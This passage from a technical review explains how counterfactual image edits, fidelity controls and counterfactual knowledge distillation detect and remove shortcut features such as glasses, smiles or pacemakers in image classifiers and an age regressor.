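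MAD = (1/N) · Σ_i |f(x_i) − f(x_i^c)|

MD = (1/N) · Σ_i (f(x_i) − f(x_i^c)).

MAD is the average size of the change. MD is the average signed change, which Weng and colleagues compute separately for images that originally had the shortcut and images that did not.

To check that these measures track a model's dependence on a shortcut, they trained classifiers on data with shortcuts of known strength. In one experiment, the classifier predicted an age class from CelebA faces, with smiling as the shortcut. In the most biased training set, everyone in one age class smiled and nobody in the other did. In a second set, 75% of one class and 25% of the other smiled, and in a third, half of each class did.

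The classifier trained on the most biased set had an AUC of 0.98 on new faces with the same bias, but only 0.65 on a balanced set. Reversing the smiles in the balanced set gave a MAD of 0.32 for this classifier, and 0.17 and 0.14 for the two trained on progressively less biased sets.

MAD doesn't fall to zero, though, even for the classifier whose training data had no link between smiling and age, because it counts every change as positive, including accidental ones. The signed differences are more informative. On average, removing a smile lowered this classifier's confidence by 0.09, and adding one lowered it by 0.04. If smiling had a real effect, the two edits would move the confidence in opposite directions, so much of the change probably comes from the editing itself.

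If smiling has an effect e and every edit also lowers the confidence by some amount a, then e + a = 0.09 and a − e = 0.04. So e is half the difference between the two MDs, or 0.025, and a is 0.065. The table applies this calculation to all four of Weng and colleagues' experiments. The percentages are the share of positive cases that had the shortcut in training, so 50% means no bias.

| Task and shortcut | MAD at 100% | MAD at 75% | MAD at 50% | e at 100% | e at 75% | e at 50% |
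|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.130 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.175 | 0.050 | −0.005 |
| Age class, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.315 | 0.110 | 0.025 |

With balanced training data, e is close to zero in every task, as it should be. The calculation assumes that adding a shortcut has the same side effect as removing it. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but the calculation seems to remove most of the background that MAD includes.

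Confidence can still understate a shift when the classifier is very sure. A classifier usually computes a raw score and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. With the usual logistic function, raising the score from −5 to −4 increases the confidence by only 0.01, while raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 increases it by 0.24.

Ha and Bender's regressor predicts age directly, so the equivalent of MD is an average shift in years. If 1 on its scale stands for 100 years, the shift is

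(100/N) · Σ_i (f(x_i with glasses) − f(x_i without glasses)).

One would calculate the average change in predicted age separately for faces that gained glasses and faces that lost them. Suppose adding glasses raises the predicted age by nine years on average and removing them lowers it by five. The same reasoning as for smiles gives seven years for the glasses and two for the side effects of editing. One could also apply Weng and colleagues' check by training regressors on datasets in which people with glasses are on average 20, 10 and 0 years older than the others, and seeing whether the measured shift shrinks towards zero.

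This approach can separate the effects of two features that usually occur together, whereas comparing accuracy across groups of images cannot. Weng and colleagues give the example of pacemakers and text markers on X-rays. If most X-rays with a pacemaker also have a text marker, a drop in accuracy on images with neither could be due to the absence of either or both. Removing only the pacemaker from an image tests its effect separately.

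The edit must leave the other features alone, however, and Weng and colleagues found that FastDiME sometimes changes more than the shortcut. The mask helps with small objects such as pacemakers and glasses, but it would help little with lighting or skin tone, which affect the whole picture. For the medical images, they also trained the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use signs of disease to recognise the shortcut. For the age regressor, one could train the glasses classifier on people within a narrow age range, so that it would be less likely to associate glasses with wrinkles.

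## Telling the regressor's behaviour from the generator's

When Diff-AE-RE ages a face and adds glasses, the picture alone doesn't show whether the glasses come from the regressor, the generator or the search that connects them.

The regressor is responsible for the added glasses if it predicts a higher age for a face with glasses. The gradient then points towards glasses, and the search adds them, as it adds wrinkles, because they raise the predicted age.

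The generator can add glasses even when they don't affect the regressor's prediction. Suppose raising one number in the semantic code by 1 deepens the wrinkles by one unit and darkens a pair of frames by half a unit, because wrinkles and glasses often occurred together in the generator's training images. If the regressor adds 10 years per unit of wrinkles and c years per unit of frames, the slope of the prediction with respect to this number is 10 + 0.5c. With c = 0, the slope is 10, so a search for a higher predicted age raises the number and glasses appear. Even with c = −4, where glasses lower the predicted age, the slope is 8 and the search still adds them. A separate number that controlled only the frames would let the search remove them, but training a diffusion autoencoder doesn't guarantee that the code contains one.

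The search can exaggerate a small effect. Because Adam changes uninfluential numbers in the code about as fast as influential ones, a number that draws glasses may change as much as one that deepens wrinkles, even if glasses add only a few months to the prediction. The search can also exploit irregularities in the model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images. In a regressor, for example, half-drawn glasses might raise the predicted age by ten years and a finished pair by only two. To avoid this problem, they train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradients, while the original classifier still decides when the search stops.

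The diffusion autoencoder was trained on FFHQ and the regressor's last layer on IMDB-WIKI, so the link between glasses and age may be stronger in one dataset than in the other. Ha and Bender don't measure it in either, but both datasets probably contain it because older people wear glasses more often. If FFHQ didn't, the generator would not have learned to pair glasses with wrinkles, and the regressor would be the more likely source. With AC-RE, the two models are even less independent, because its diffusion model was trained on CelebA-HQ and the regressor's frozen layers come from a classifier presumably trained on the same faces.

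### Building edits without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that generative counterfactuals explain one black box with another, which makes it hard to tell whether an edit reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's assumptions about images or an artefact of the optimisation. Their method, which they tested on medical classifiers, uses material from images that the classifier already labels as diseased instead of a generator.

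A tool called ReX first finds a small set of pixels in each of these images that is enough to produce the "diseased" label. It divides the image into four parts, blacks out every combination of them and runs the classifier on each version. It subdivides the combinations that keep the label, repeats the process from other random divisions, and ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the label. It then takes the top-ranked pixels, adding more until they are enough on their own. For a stricter version, which Kelly and colleagues call a complete explanation, blacking out only these pixels must also change the label.

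To edit an image that the classifier labels as healthy, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar image with the label "diseased".
2. List the distinct pixel values in that image's explanation.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, either where the explanation was centred or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, a little further each time, until the label changes or the image is too far from the original.
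5. If the label hasn't changed, try a larger rectangle.
6. Once it has changed, smooth the outline of the edited area.

(The published pseudocode returns the smoothed image without running the classifier on it again, so a user should add that check.)

Kelly and colleagues tried this method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With complete explanations, it changed the label for 85% of the scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and for 67% of the lesions within 0.48. A diffusion method, MoPaDi, also changed labels, but its edited scans were much further from the originals. On skin lesions, MoPaDi succeeded more often than the first method when the distance limit was loose enough. A third method, based on a generative adversarial network, turned quite different originals into nearly the same picture. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator had learned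 a shortcut of its own.

The comparison somewhat favours their method because it measures success within a small distance. Adversarial examples also achieve this, so the measure can't show that an edit means anything to a person. The method also copies pixel values without their arrangement, so it couldn't draw a pair of glasses, though it can show that a bright patch in one place is enough for the label "tumour".

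ReX has to run the classifier on many blacked-out versions of every reference image, though it does this only once per classifier. The reference images must also be varied enough to supply useful pixel values. Even without a generator, some outside influences remain, because someone chooses the rectangle and the value that replaces hidden pixels, and a mostly black image is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Kelly and colleagues don't aim for anatomically plausible edits, and they leave testing whether clinicians find the edits useful to future work.

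Adapting the method to a regressor would mean replacing "keeps the label" with something like "keeps the predicted age within a set tolerance of 80". Blacking out part of a face could easily shift the prediction by more than the tolerance, and the explanation would then include most of the face.

### What a direct test can settle

For the age regressor, a direct test like the one with glasses is a simpler answer to the objection, because the result doesn't depend on why the generator drew the glasses. The generator only has to suggest features worth testing. If the regressor ignores glasses, its prediction won't change, and ruling them out will have taken an afternoon.

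A direct test works best for features that one can add or remove on their own. Diff-AE-RE also widened necks and darkened whole pictures, and widening a neck without changing anything else is much harder. A direct test also doesn't help with a shortcut that never shows up in the edits.

### Shortcuts that never appear in the edits

Some shortcuts are missing from the counterfactuals because the generator can't draw them. Suppose the photographs of one age group are mostly old prints, and a regressor has learned to use film grain as a sign of age. Diff-AE-RE's edits would probably never show this, because it lost the faint noise in the red-square images. A generator trained on X-rays from one hospital would have similar trouble drawing the text marker that another hospital prints in the corner.

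Ha and Bender warn that strictly penalising large pixel changes, which discourages edits involving glasses, may also misrepresent the model's behaviour.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* describes a penalty that suppresses shortcuts on purpose. The method, CECAS, resembles ACE and also explains classifiers. It trains a variational autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part, then trains a small auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious part alone. The search minimises

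L(F(x′), y′) + α · L_S(z, z′),

where L is the usual classification loss on the filtered image and y′ is the desired class. z and z′ are the auxiliary classifier's outputs for the original and the edited image, and L_S grows as they move apart. An edit therefore costs more if it changes spurious features that help to predict the label.

The paper concedes that the classifier may rely on these features, but argues that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what to change, but leaving these features alone hides evidence from someone checking a model. For example, the dark patches that ACE put on women's chins are a useful hint that a classifier links beards with age, and CECAS is designed to prevent such changes. One could still use CECAS to check a model by making each edit with and without the penalty, then directly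 testing any change that appears only when the penalty is off.

A shortcut can also stay hidden because the search can reach its target without it. If wrinkles and grey hair are enough to raise the prediction to 75, the search stops there, even if glasses would have raised it too. Bender and colleagues address this by making several edits of each image and blocking the changes that earlier edits used. In their illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first edit removes the bow tie, so the next has to keep it and removes the hat instead. They typically got only one or two distinct edits per image. For an age regressor, blocking wrinkles and grey hair would force the search to find another way to raise the prediction, making glasses more likely to appear.

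A set of edits that shows only natural signs of ageing is at best weak evidence that the regressor doesn't rely on shortcuts, and it is weaker still if nobody has checked that the generator can produce the likely ones.

### Can people find a shortcut they don't know about?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether older kinds of explanation can detect spurious correlations. They built shortcuts into the training data of classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one test, they stamped the tag on every hand X-ray from a child before puberty and trained a network to sort the X-rays into five bone-age groups.

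To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They classed a network as spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network using four heatmap methods; TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user defines; and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

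With the tag in the picture, the spurious network's heatmaps were fairly similar to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. For bone age, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the normal network's heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, even though that network ignored the tag, so heatmaps can wrongly suggest that a network relies on a feature it ignores. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blurred background.

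More realistically, a user doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't expose the shortcut in this case, but their heatmap results are less clear. For bone age, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 between the heatmaps for the spurious and normal networks. These are weak similarities by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ, though a person may not have been able to interpret the difference.

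They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people gave a spurious classifier a median rating of 3 with any of the three explanations tested and 4 with no explanation. Of those who were warned, only people using TCAV clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks on simple synthetic images. They trained another classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean network. It was right 71% to 89% of the time on networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

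Neither study tested counterfactuals, which can add a tag to an X-ray that lacks one. A heatmap can only highlight what is already in the picture, so without a tag it gives the user little evidence of whether the model relies on tags. But a counterfactual reveals that reliance only if the generator can draw a tag, the search arrives at an edit that includes it, and the user notices it and realises that it shouldn't affect the prediction.

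The closest evidence on the last two steps comes from Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They asked 240 people which features a classifier used to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal that differ in leg position. The training data also linked the class to the animals' colour and to the shape of the blocks that make up their bodies. One group saw counterfactuals from an invertible network, which was both classifier and generator, so there was no second black box. Another group saw only a grid of ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's output.

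The two groups did about equally well overall, although the counterfactuals helped people judge some features more accurately. Removing the separate generator therefore did not make counterfactuals clearly better than a sorted grid. However, the shortcuts were subtle, and harder to spot than a pair of glasses. Changing the colour reversed only 7% of the classifier's decisions, and changing the block shape reversed 4%.

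Sixt and colleagues' grid is also easy to copy for an age regressor. A researcher can sort a few hundred photographs of people in their thirties by predicted age and look for features that become more common as predicted age rises. If glasses do, it is worth testing their effect on the prediction directly, even if no edit adds them.

### Faithful to what?

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) try to make counterfactuals more faithful to the classifier. They adopt a definition of faithfulness as consistency with what the classifier has learned about the data, which they take to be its internal features and decision boundaries. Their method, Mirror-CFE, therefore works in the classifier's feature space instead of a separate encoder's.

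Mirror-CFE reflects these features across the boundary between two classes, as Atad and colleagues did with semantic codes. Let z be the features that the classifier computes just before its last layer, n the difference between the last layer's weights for the new class and the old one, and b the difference between the constants. The method moves the features to

z_k = z − 2k · (n·z + b) · n/‖n‖².

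At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the mirror image of their starting point, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. (The printed formula divides by ‖n‖ only once, so it is correct only if n has length 1.)

The method still needs a generator to produce the image. Chowdhury and colleagues train an image decoder for this, alongside a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. Extra connections pass detail from the original image to the decoder, because larger images were blurred without them.

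Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness by running the classifier on the finished picture and comparing the resulting features and confidence with the intended ones. The confidence was off by 0.014 to 0.024 on average for handwritten digits, clothing and blood cells. They report no such figures for faces, or for other methods, which have no intended features to compare with.

The test confirms that the picture affects the classifier as planned, but not that every visible change contributes to the effect. As with Zhao and colleagues' decoder, glasses could appear even if the classifier ignores them. An adversarial pattern can also pass the test. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that for blood cells, and for most of the clothing, the first edit to change the class was an adversarial example. Visible changes appeared only further along the path.

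Ha and Bender's regressor also ends in a single linear layer, so a formula like the one Atad and colleagues use to reach a target grade would give features that yield a predicted age of 80, without a search. But there may be no real 80-year-old whose face has these features, and a decoder would still have to generate an image to match them.

### Controls

Anyone with access to the models can run four controls on the edits. The table shows what each outcome means for the glasses.

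| Control | If glasses appear | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode a face without editing it | The generator adds them unprompted | The generator may still add them when the code changes |
| Repeat the edits with a second generator | The regressor is the likelier source, unless both generators link glasses with age | The first generator probably added them, unless the second can't draw them |
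| Repeat the edits with a regressor retrained on data where glasses and age are unrelated | The generator or the search can add them without that correlation | The original regressor probably responds to glasses |
| Repeat the edits with a regressor that has random weights | The generator or the search adds them whatever the regressor has learned | The generator may still add them along with wrinkles |

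The regressor also has to be run on the unedited reconstruction. If it predicts an age of 20 for a photograph and 24 for its reconstruction, four years of any change in prediction from the photograph to the edited image come from the reconstruction.

A second generator is most useful if glasses are equally common at every age in its training images, for example because someone selected the images that way. One can check that it can draw glasses by having it reconstruct faces that already have them. AC-RE isn't a good choice for this second generator because it has difficulty adding objects.

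Comparing the original regressor with the retrained one separates the sources best, because the generator and the search stay the same. This follows Adebayo and colleagues, who compared networks with and without a known shortcut. Suppose that edits towards 80 add glasses to 40% of faces with the original regressor and 25% with the retrained one. The difference of 15 percentage points comes from what the original regressor learned about glasses, and most of the remaining 25% probably comes from the generator and the search. With 200 faces per regressor, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 9 points.

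Balancing the data usually means discarding photographs, so the retrained regressor should be compared with one trained on an equally small random sample. Two training runs on the same data can also give different edits, so each version should be trained several times. This takes little compute for Ha and Bender's regressor, because only its last layer needs training. But the frozen layers may combine glasses with wrinkles around the eyes in a single feature, which a new last layer can't separate. Testing the retrained regressor directly will show whether it still responds to glasses.

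A target of 80 has no meaning for the regressor with random weights, and its predictions may hardly differ between faces. A workable substitute is to measure the standard deviation of each regressor's predictions across the dataset and request a change of the same number of standard deviations from both. Even then, a random regressor does not particularly steer the search towards adding wrinkles, so this control would not detect a generator that draws glasses only on wrinkled faces.

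## Retraining a model after a shortcut is found

The edits that expose a shortcut can also help remove it. If a regressor predicts 37 for a photograph of a 30-year-old edited to add glasses, one can add the edited photograph to the training data with the label 30 and retrain the regressor. Ha and Bender did not report trying this, and the published experiments with the approach used classifiers.

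### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method, which they abbreviate to CFKD. (A "Clever Hans" predictor is one that relies on shortcuts. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues.) CFKD works as follows:

1. Edit training images until the classifier assigns them to a different class.
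2. Show each original and its edit to a teacher, either a person or a stronger model, who decides whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.
3. If it did, label the edited image with the new class. If not, keep the original label.
4. Add the edited images to the training data and retrain the classifier.
5. Make new edits with the retrained classifier and repeat.

The idea came from a project on ovarian follicles in rats. Pathologists distinguish primordial from growing follicles by the layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell. Heatmaps didn't reveal how a trained model made the distinction, but counterfactuals for a classifier trained on the same follicles mostly changed the follicle's size. Growing follicles tend to be larger, and in a later version of the dataset, size alone would correctly classify 82% of the 1,507 images.

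When an edit enlarged a primordial follicle without adding cells, the expert rejected it, and the edited image was added to the training data with the label "primordial". After three rounds of 100 edits each, the new edits removed granulosa cells instead.

The search continues past the class boundary until the classifier is 80% confident, because training on images right at the boundary would hardly change the classifier. Bender and colleagues choose the best round by "feedback accuracy", the share of edits to validation images that the teacher accepts. Ordinary validation accuracy is misleading because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut.

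### Results for classifiers

A larger study, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), compared CFKD with five other repair methods. The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut. The first four tasks used 1,000 training images, with a correlation of 0.96 between class and shortcut.

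| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type, size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues point out that the other methods had an advantage because they received perfect labels for the shortcut. CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher in most of these experiments was an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. The 2023 paper concedes that anyone who has such data should simply train the model on it. The table therefore shows how well CFKD works with an unusually good teacher. In a test on the squares, human teachers also improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did, while a teacher that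 answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

CFKD's results also depend on the method that makes the edits. The results above used SCE, the method from the previous section that makes several distinct edits of each image. With ACE, CFKD did almost as well on the copyright tag (79.4%) but brought no improvement for the squares or the tissue. AC-RE would be a poor choice for a shortcut involving glasses because it has difficulty drawing them.

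*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also found CFKD the most consistently effective of the methods it compared. The study shares two authors with the 2025 paper, so it isn't an independent check. It warns that choosing between repaired models becomes unreliable when the validation data contains very few images that break the correlation.

### Faster edits along separate directions

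CFKD needs many edits, and generating them by gradient search is slow. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) replaces the search with a formula. The paper's model, DiDAE, is a diffusion autoencoder that uses a frozen foundation model (a large pretrained network such as CLIP) as its semantic encoder. Bender and Morik train only the decoder.

Bender and Morik then split the embedding z that the foundation model computes for an image into separate directions v_k. If attribute labels are available, they rotate the embedding so that its directions line up with the attributes as closely as possible. Otherwise they take the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which may not correspond to anything a person could name.

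To explain a classifier, they fit a linear function w·z that imitates its score, with the class boundary at 0. They then make one edit for each direction:

z′ = z − 2 · (w·z) / (w·v_k) · v_k.

Multiplying both sides by w gives w·z′ = −w·z, so each edit flips the sign of the score while moving in a single direction. One edit might change only the hair colour and another only the make-up. But if a direction barely affects the score, w·v_k is close to zero and the step becomes very large, so the decoded picture is unlikely to be usable.

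Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on the squares and on blond hair. In both cases the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the training images, and the test images were balanced. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. "Gain" is the increase in average group accuracy after retraining, divided by the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100%.

| Source of the edits | Gain, squares | Edits per second, squares | Gain, blond hair | Edits per second, blond hair |
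|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0% | 0.02 | 18.3% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.02 | 19.9% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 8.8% | 2.95 | −5.6% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 88.8% | 0.02 | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 82.6% | 64.18 | 20.4% | 12.04 |

Average group accuracy with DiDAE was 91.9% for the squares and 78.3% for blond hair. DiDAE did better than the repair methods that don't use counterfactuals, but slightly worse than CFKD with SCE. Bender and Morik say that DiDAE is up to 3,200 times faster than SCE. That figure is for the squares, and going by the table, the factor for faces is about 600.

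The squares were also an easy case because their encoder was a custom network trained to predict the four quantities that define each image. One of these was the background brightness, so the encoder represented the shortcut from the start. An encoder may not represent a shortcut that is still unknown.

In a second experiment, Bender and Morik trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings and repaired them with CFKD. This setup is closer to Ha and Bender's regressor, in which only the last layer is trainable. Average group accuracy rose from 73.4% to 92.4% for the squares and from 55.0% to 72.3% for blond hair. Deleting the shortcut's direction from the embedding reached only 87.6% and 66.8%. Bender and Morik suggest that foundation models store the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others.

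### From a yes or no to a number

There seems to be no published test of CFKD on a regressor. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had tested it only on image classifiers. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), a paper on spurious correlations in regression, notes that existing repair methods largely assume discrete labels or groups and don't carry over directly to continuous targets. Its repair method for regressors instead models the geometric relationships between groups with different spurious attributes.

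The closest example is *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (2025), which is about the severity of knee osteoarthritis. It describes editing X-rays in both directions between each pair of neighbouring grades, adding the edited images to the training data, and fine-tuning the classifier that guided the edits. The grades are ordered, but the model is still a classifier rather than a regression model.

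With a regressor, the teacher has to supply a number as the label. This is easy if the edit adds only glasses, because the person's age hasn't changed. The 30-year-old's edited photograph is labeled 30, and training on the seven-year error lowers the prediction. The label should be the recorded age rather than the regressor's prediction for the original photograph. If there is no recorded age, as in CelebA-HQ, the original prediction can be used instead. Training on it makes the regressor ignore glasses but preserves its other errors.

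Suppose instead that Diff-AE-RE edits the face towards 80, adding wrinkles and glasses, and the prediction reaches 75. The teacher then has to estimate how old the edited face looks, perhaps 68, because neither of CFKD's two labels is right. Training on the label 30 would teach the regressor to ignore wrinkles, and training on 75 would reinforce the years it added for the glasses.

Separate directions avoid this estimate. If a direction changes only the glasses, every image edited along it keeps its recorded age. For classifiers, Bender and Morik similarly propose having a person judge a whole cluster of edits at once. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 200 edits per direction, that takes 10 judgements instead of 6,000. For a regressor, the person would only have to pick out the directions unrelated to age.

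DiDAE's formula is also simple to adapt. If w·z + b is a linear imitation of the predicted age and ỹ is the target value, the edit is

z′ = z + (ỹ − b − w·z) / (w·v_k) · v_k.

The target age has to be fairly close to the original prediction. If drawing a normal pair of glasses raises the predicted age by seven years, raising it from 30 to 80 along this direction alone would take a step about seven times as long, which would probably produce a face far from realistic.

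### Errors in the teacher's numbers

Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD is in principle as robust to a teacher's mistakes as ordinary supervised learning is to wrong labels. For a regressor trained with squared error, this is true of random mistakes, which tend to average out. If a teacher's guesses have a standard deviation of 5 years, the average of 100 guesses is uncertain by about one year either way, which is precise enough to correct a seven-year shift.

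A consistent bias doesn't average out. If the teacher also thinks that glasses make people look three years older, the regressor will learn to add three years. An oracle trained on the same photographs is likely to have this problem. A teacher who simply guesses too high for a particular face does less harm if one uses only the difference between two guesses:

label = y + t(x′) − t(x),

where y is the recorded age and t(x) and t(x′) are the teacher's guesses for the original and the edit. A teacher who guesses 34 for both versions of the 30-year-old then gives the correct label of 30. However, two independent guesses contain more random error than one, about 7 years instead of 5.

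The teacher's random errors can also cause a bias if one discards some edits. The pseudocode in the 2025 and 2026 papers keeps only the edits that the teacher rejects. For a regressor, the equivalent would be to keep an edit only if the teacher's guess differs from the prediction by more than the five-year tolerance. Suppose the predictions are three years too high and the guesses again have a standard deviation of five years. The guesses that pass this filter are on average 6.2 years below the prediction, so retraining on them would overcorrect. With a noisy teacher, it is better to keep every edit, as in the 2023 version.

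The image editor can introduce a new error. If every edited photograph in the training data shows added glasses, the regressor may learn to ignore glasses only in pictures with traces of editing. Including edited photographs without glasses as controls makes those traces a less reliable sign that glasses were added.

### When the feature is a real correlate

Glasses carry some information about age, so a regressor that ignores them may become less accurate. The earlier example gives an idea of how much accuracy it could lose. In that example, each face could equally well belong to a 40-year-old or a 50-year-old, and 30% of the 40-year-olds and 50% of the 50-year-olds wear glasses. The table compares three regressors that all predict 45 on average. Its middle columns show how far the average prediction is above or below the average true age of each group.

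| Regressor | Error with glasses | Error without glasses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 7 years for glasses | +3.0 years | −2.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Adds 2.1 years, the best possible | 0 | 0 | 4.9 years |
| Ignores glasses | −1.3 years | +0.8 years | 5.0 years |

Removing the seven-year effect of glasses improves accuracy here. With the effect reduced to zero, the error is only 0.1 years higher than that of the best possible regressor. This gap would be larger for a feature more closely tied to age. It also depends on the intended population, since glasses may predict age better in some countries or age groups than in others.

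The better regressor depends on the use. The second is better for estimating the average age of glasses wearers in a crowd, because the third is biased for that group. The third is better for age checks in alcohol sales, because nobody can change the result by putting on glasses.

Adding edited images to the training data can weaken the shortcut. In this example, adding a copy with glasses for every face without them reduces the effect of glasses from 2.1 years to 0.8. Also adding a copy without glasses for every face that has them reduces it to zero. Adding fewer edited copies would leave more of the effect.

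In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the feature occurs equally often with every target, and that the loss can fall unequally on different groups. They analyse linear regression models with more adjustable weights than the training data can determine.

A toy example shows how removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy. Suppose wrinkles and grey hair each add 20 years to a person's age, and the strength of their glasses equals the number of these signs they have. The only training example has wrinkles, no grey hair and glasses of strength 1, and is 20 years above the baseline. Many sets of weights fit this example, and such models tend to settle on the set with the smallest sum of squares. With glasses as an input, the model adds 10 years for wrinkles and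 10 for each unit of glasses strength. Without glasses, it adds 20 years for wrinkles. For a person with both signs, who is 40 years above the baseline, the first model predicts 30 years above it and the second predicts 20. The first model is closer because the strength of the glasses gives it some information about grey hair, which the training data didn't cover.

Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on others. They report that robust self-training, a different repair method, can remove such features without reducing overall accuracy.

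### Checking the repair

The first check is to repeat the direct feature test on faces that were not used for retraining, preferably with a different image editor or with real pairs of photographs. If adding glasses raised the predicted age by seven years before retraining and by half a year afterwards, the repair has largely worked. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes a classifier that relied on the view from which an X-ray was taken to diagnose fluid around the lungs. Under the strongest bias, retraining with edits that switched the view reduced the change rate, the paper's measure of this reliance, from 0.593 to 0.115. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis did not keep the reliance as low.

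The direct test can't show whether the regressor has become less accurate, so one also has to measure its error on real photographs with recorded ages, separately for people with and without glasses. Both the average absolute error and the average signed error are useful, since the signed error shows whether the regressor now underestimates the ages of glasses wearers. The photographs should come from the intended population, and the results should also be broken down by sex and age band because of Khani and Liang's finding.

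New counterfactuals can show whether the retrained regressor has switched to another shortcut. If edits towards age 80 stop adding glasses but add earrings more often than before, earrings need a direct test too. Where the teacher supplies ages for these edits, the average absolute difference between those ages and the regressor's predictions replaces feedback accuracy. If the teacher is an oracle, this is Ha and Bender's Oracle MAE.

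Some of the change may also come from retraining itself. Retraining a second regressor for equally long, with the control edits but without the added glasses, would measure how much. If the second regressor's glasses effect falls from seven years to four, only the first regressor's reduction below four can be attributed to the glasses edits.
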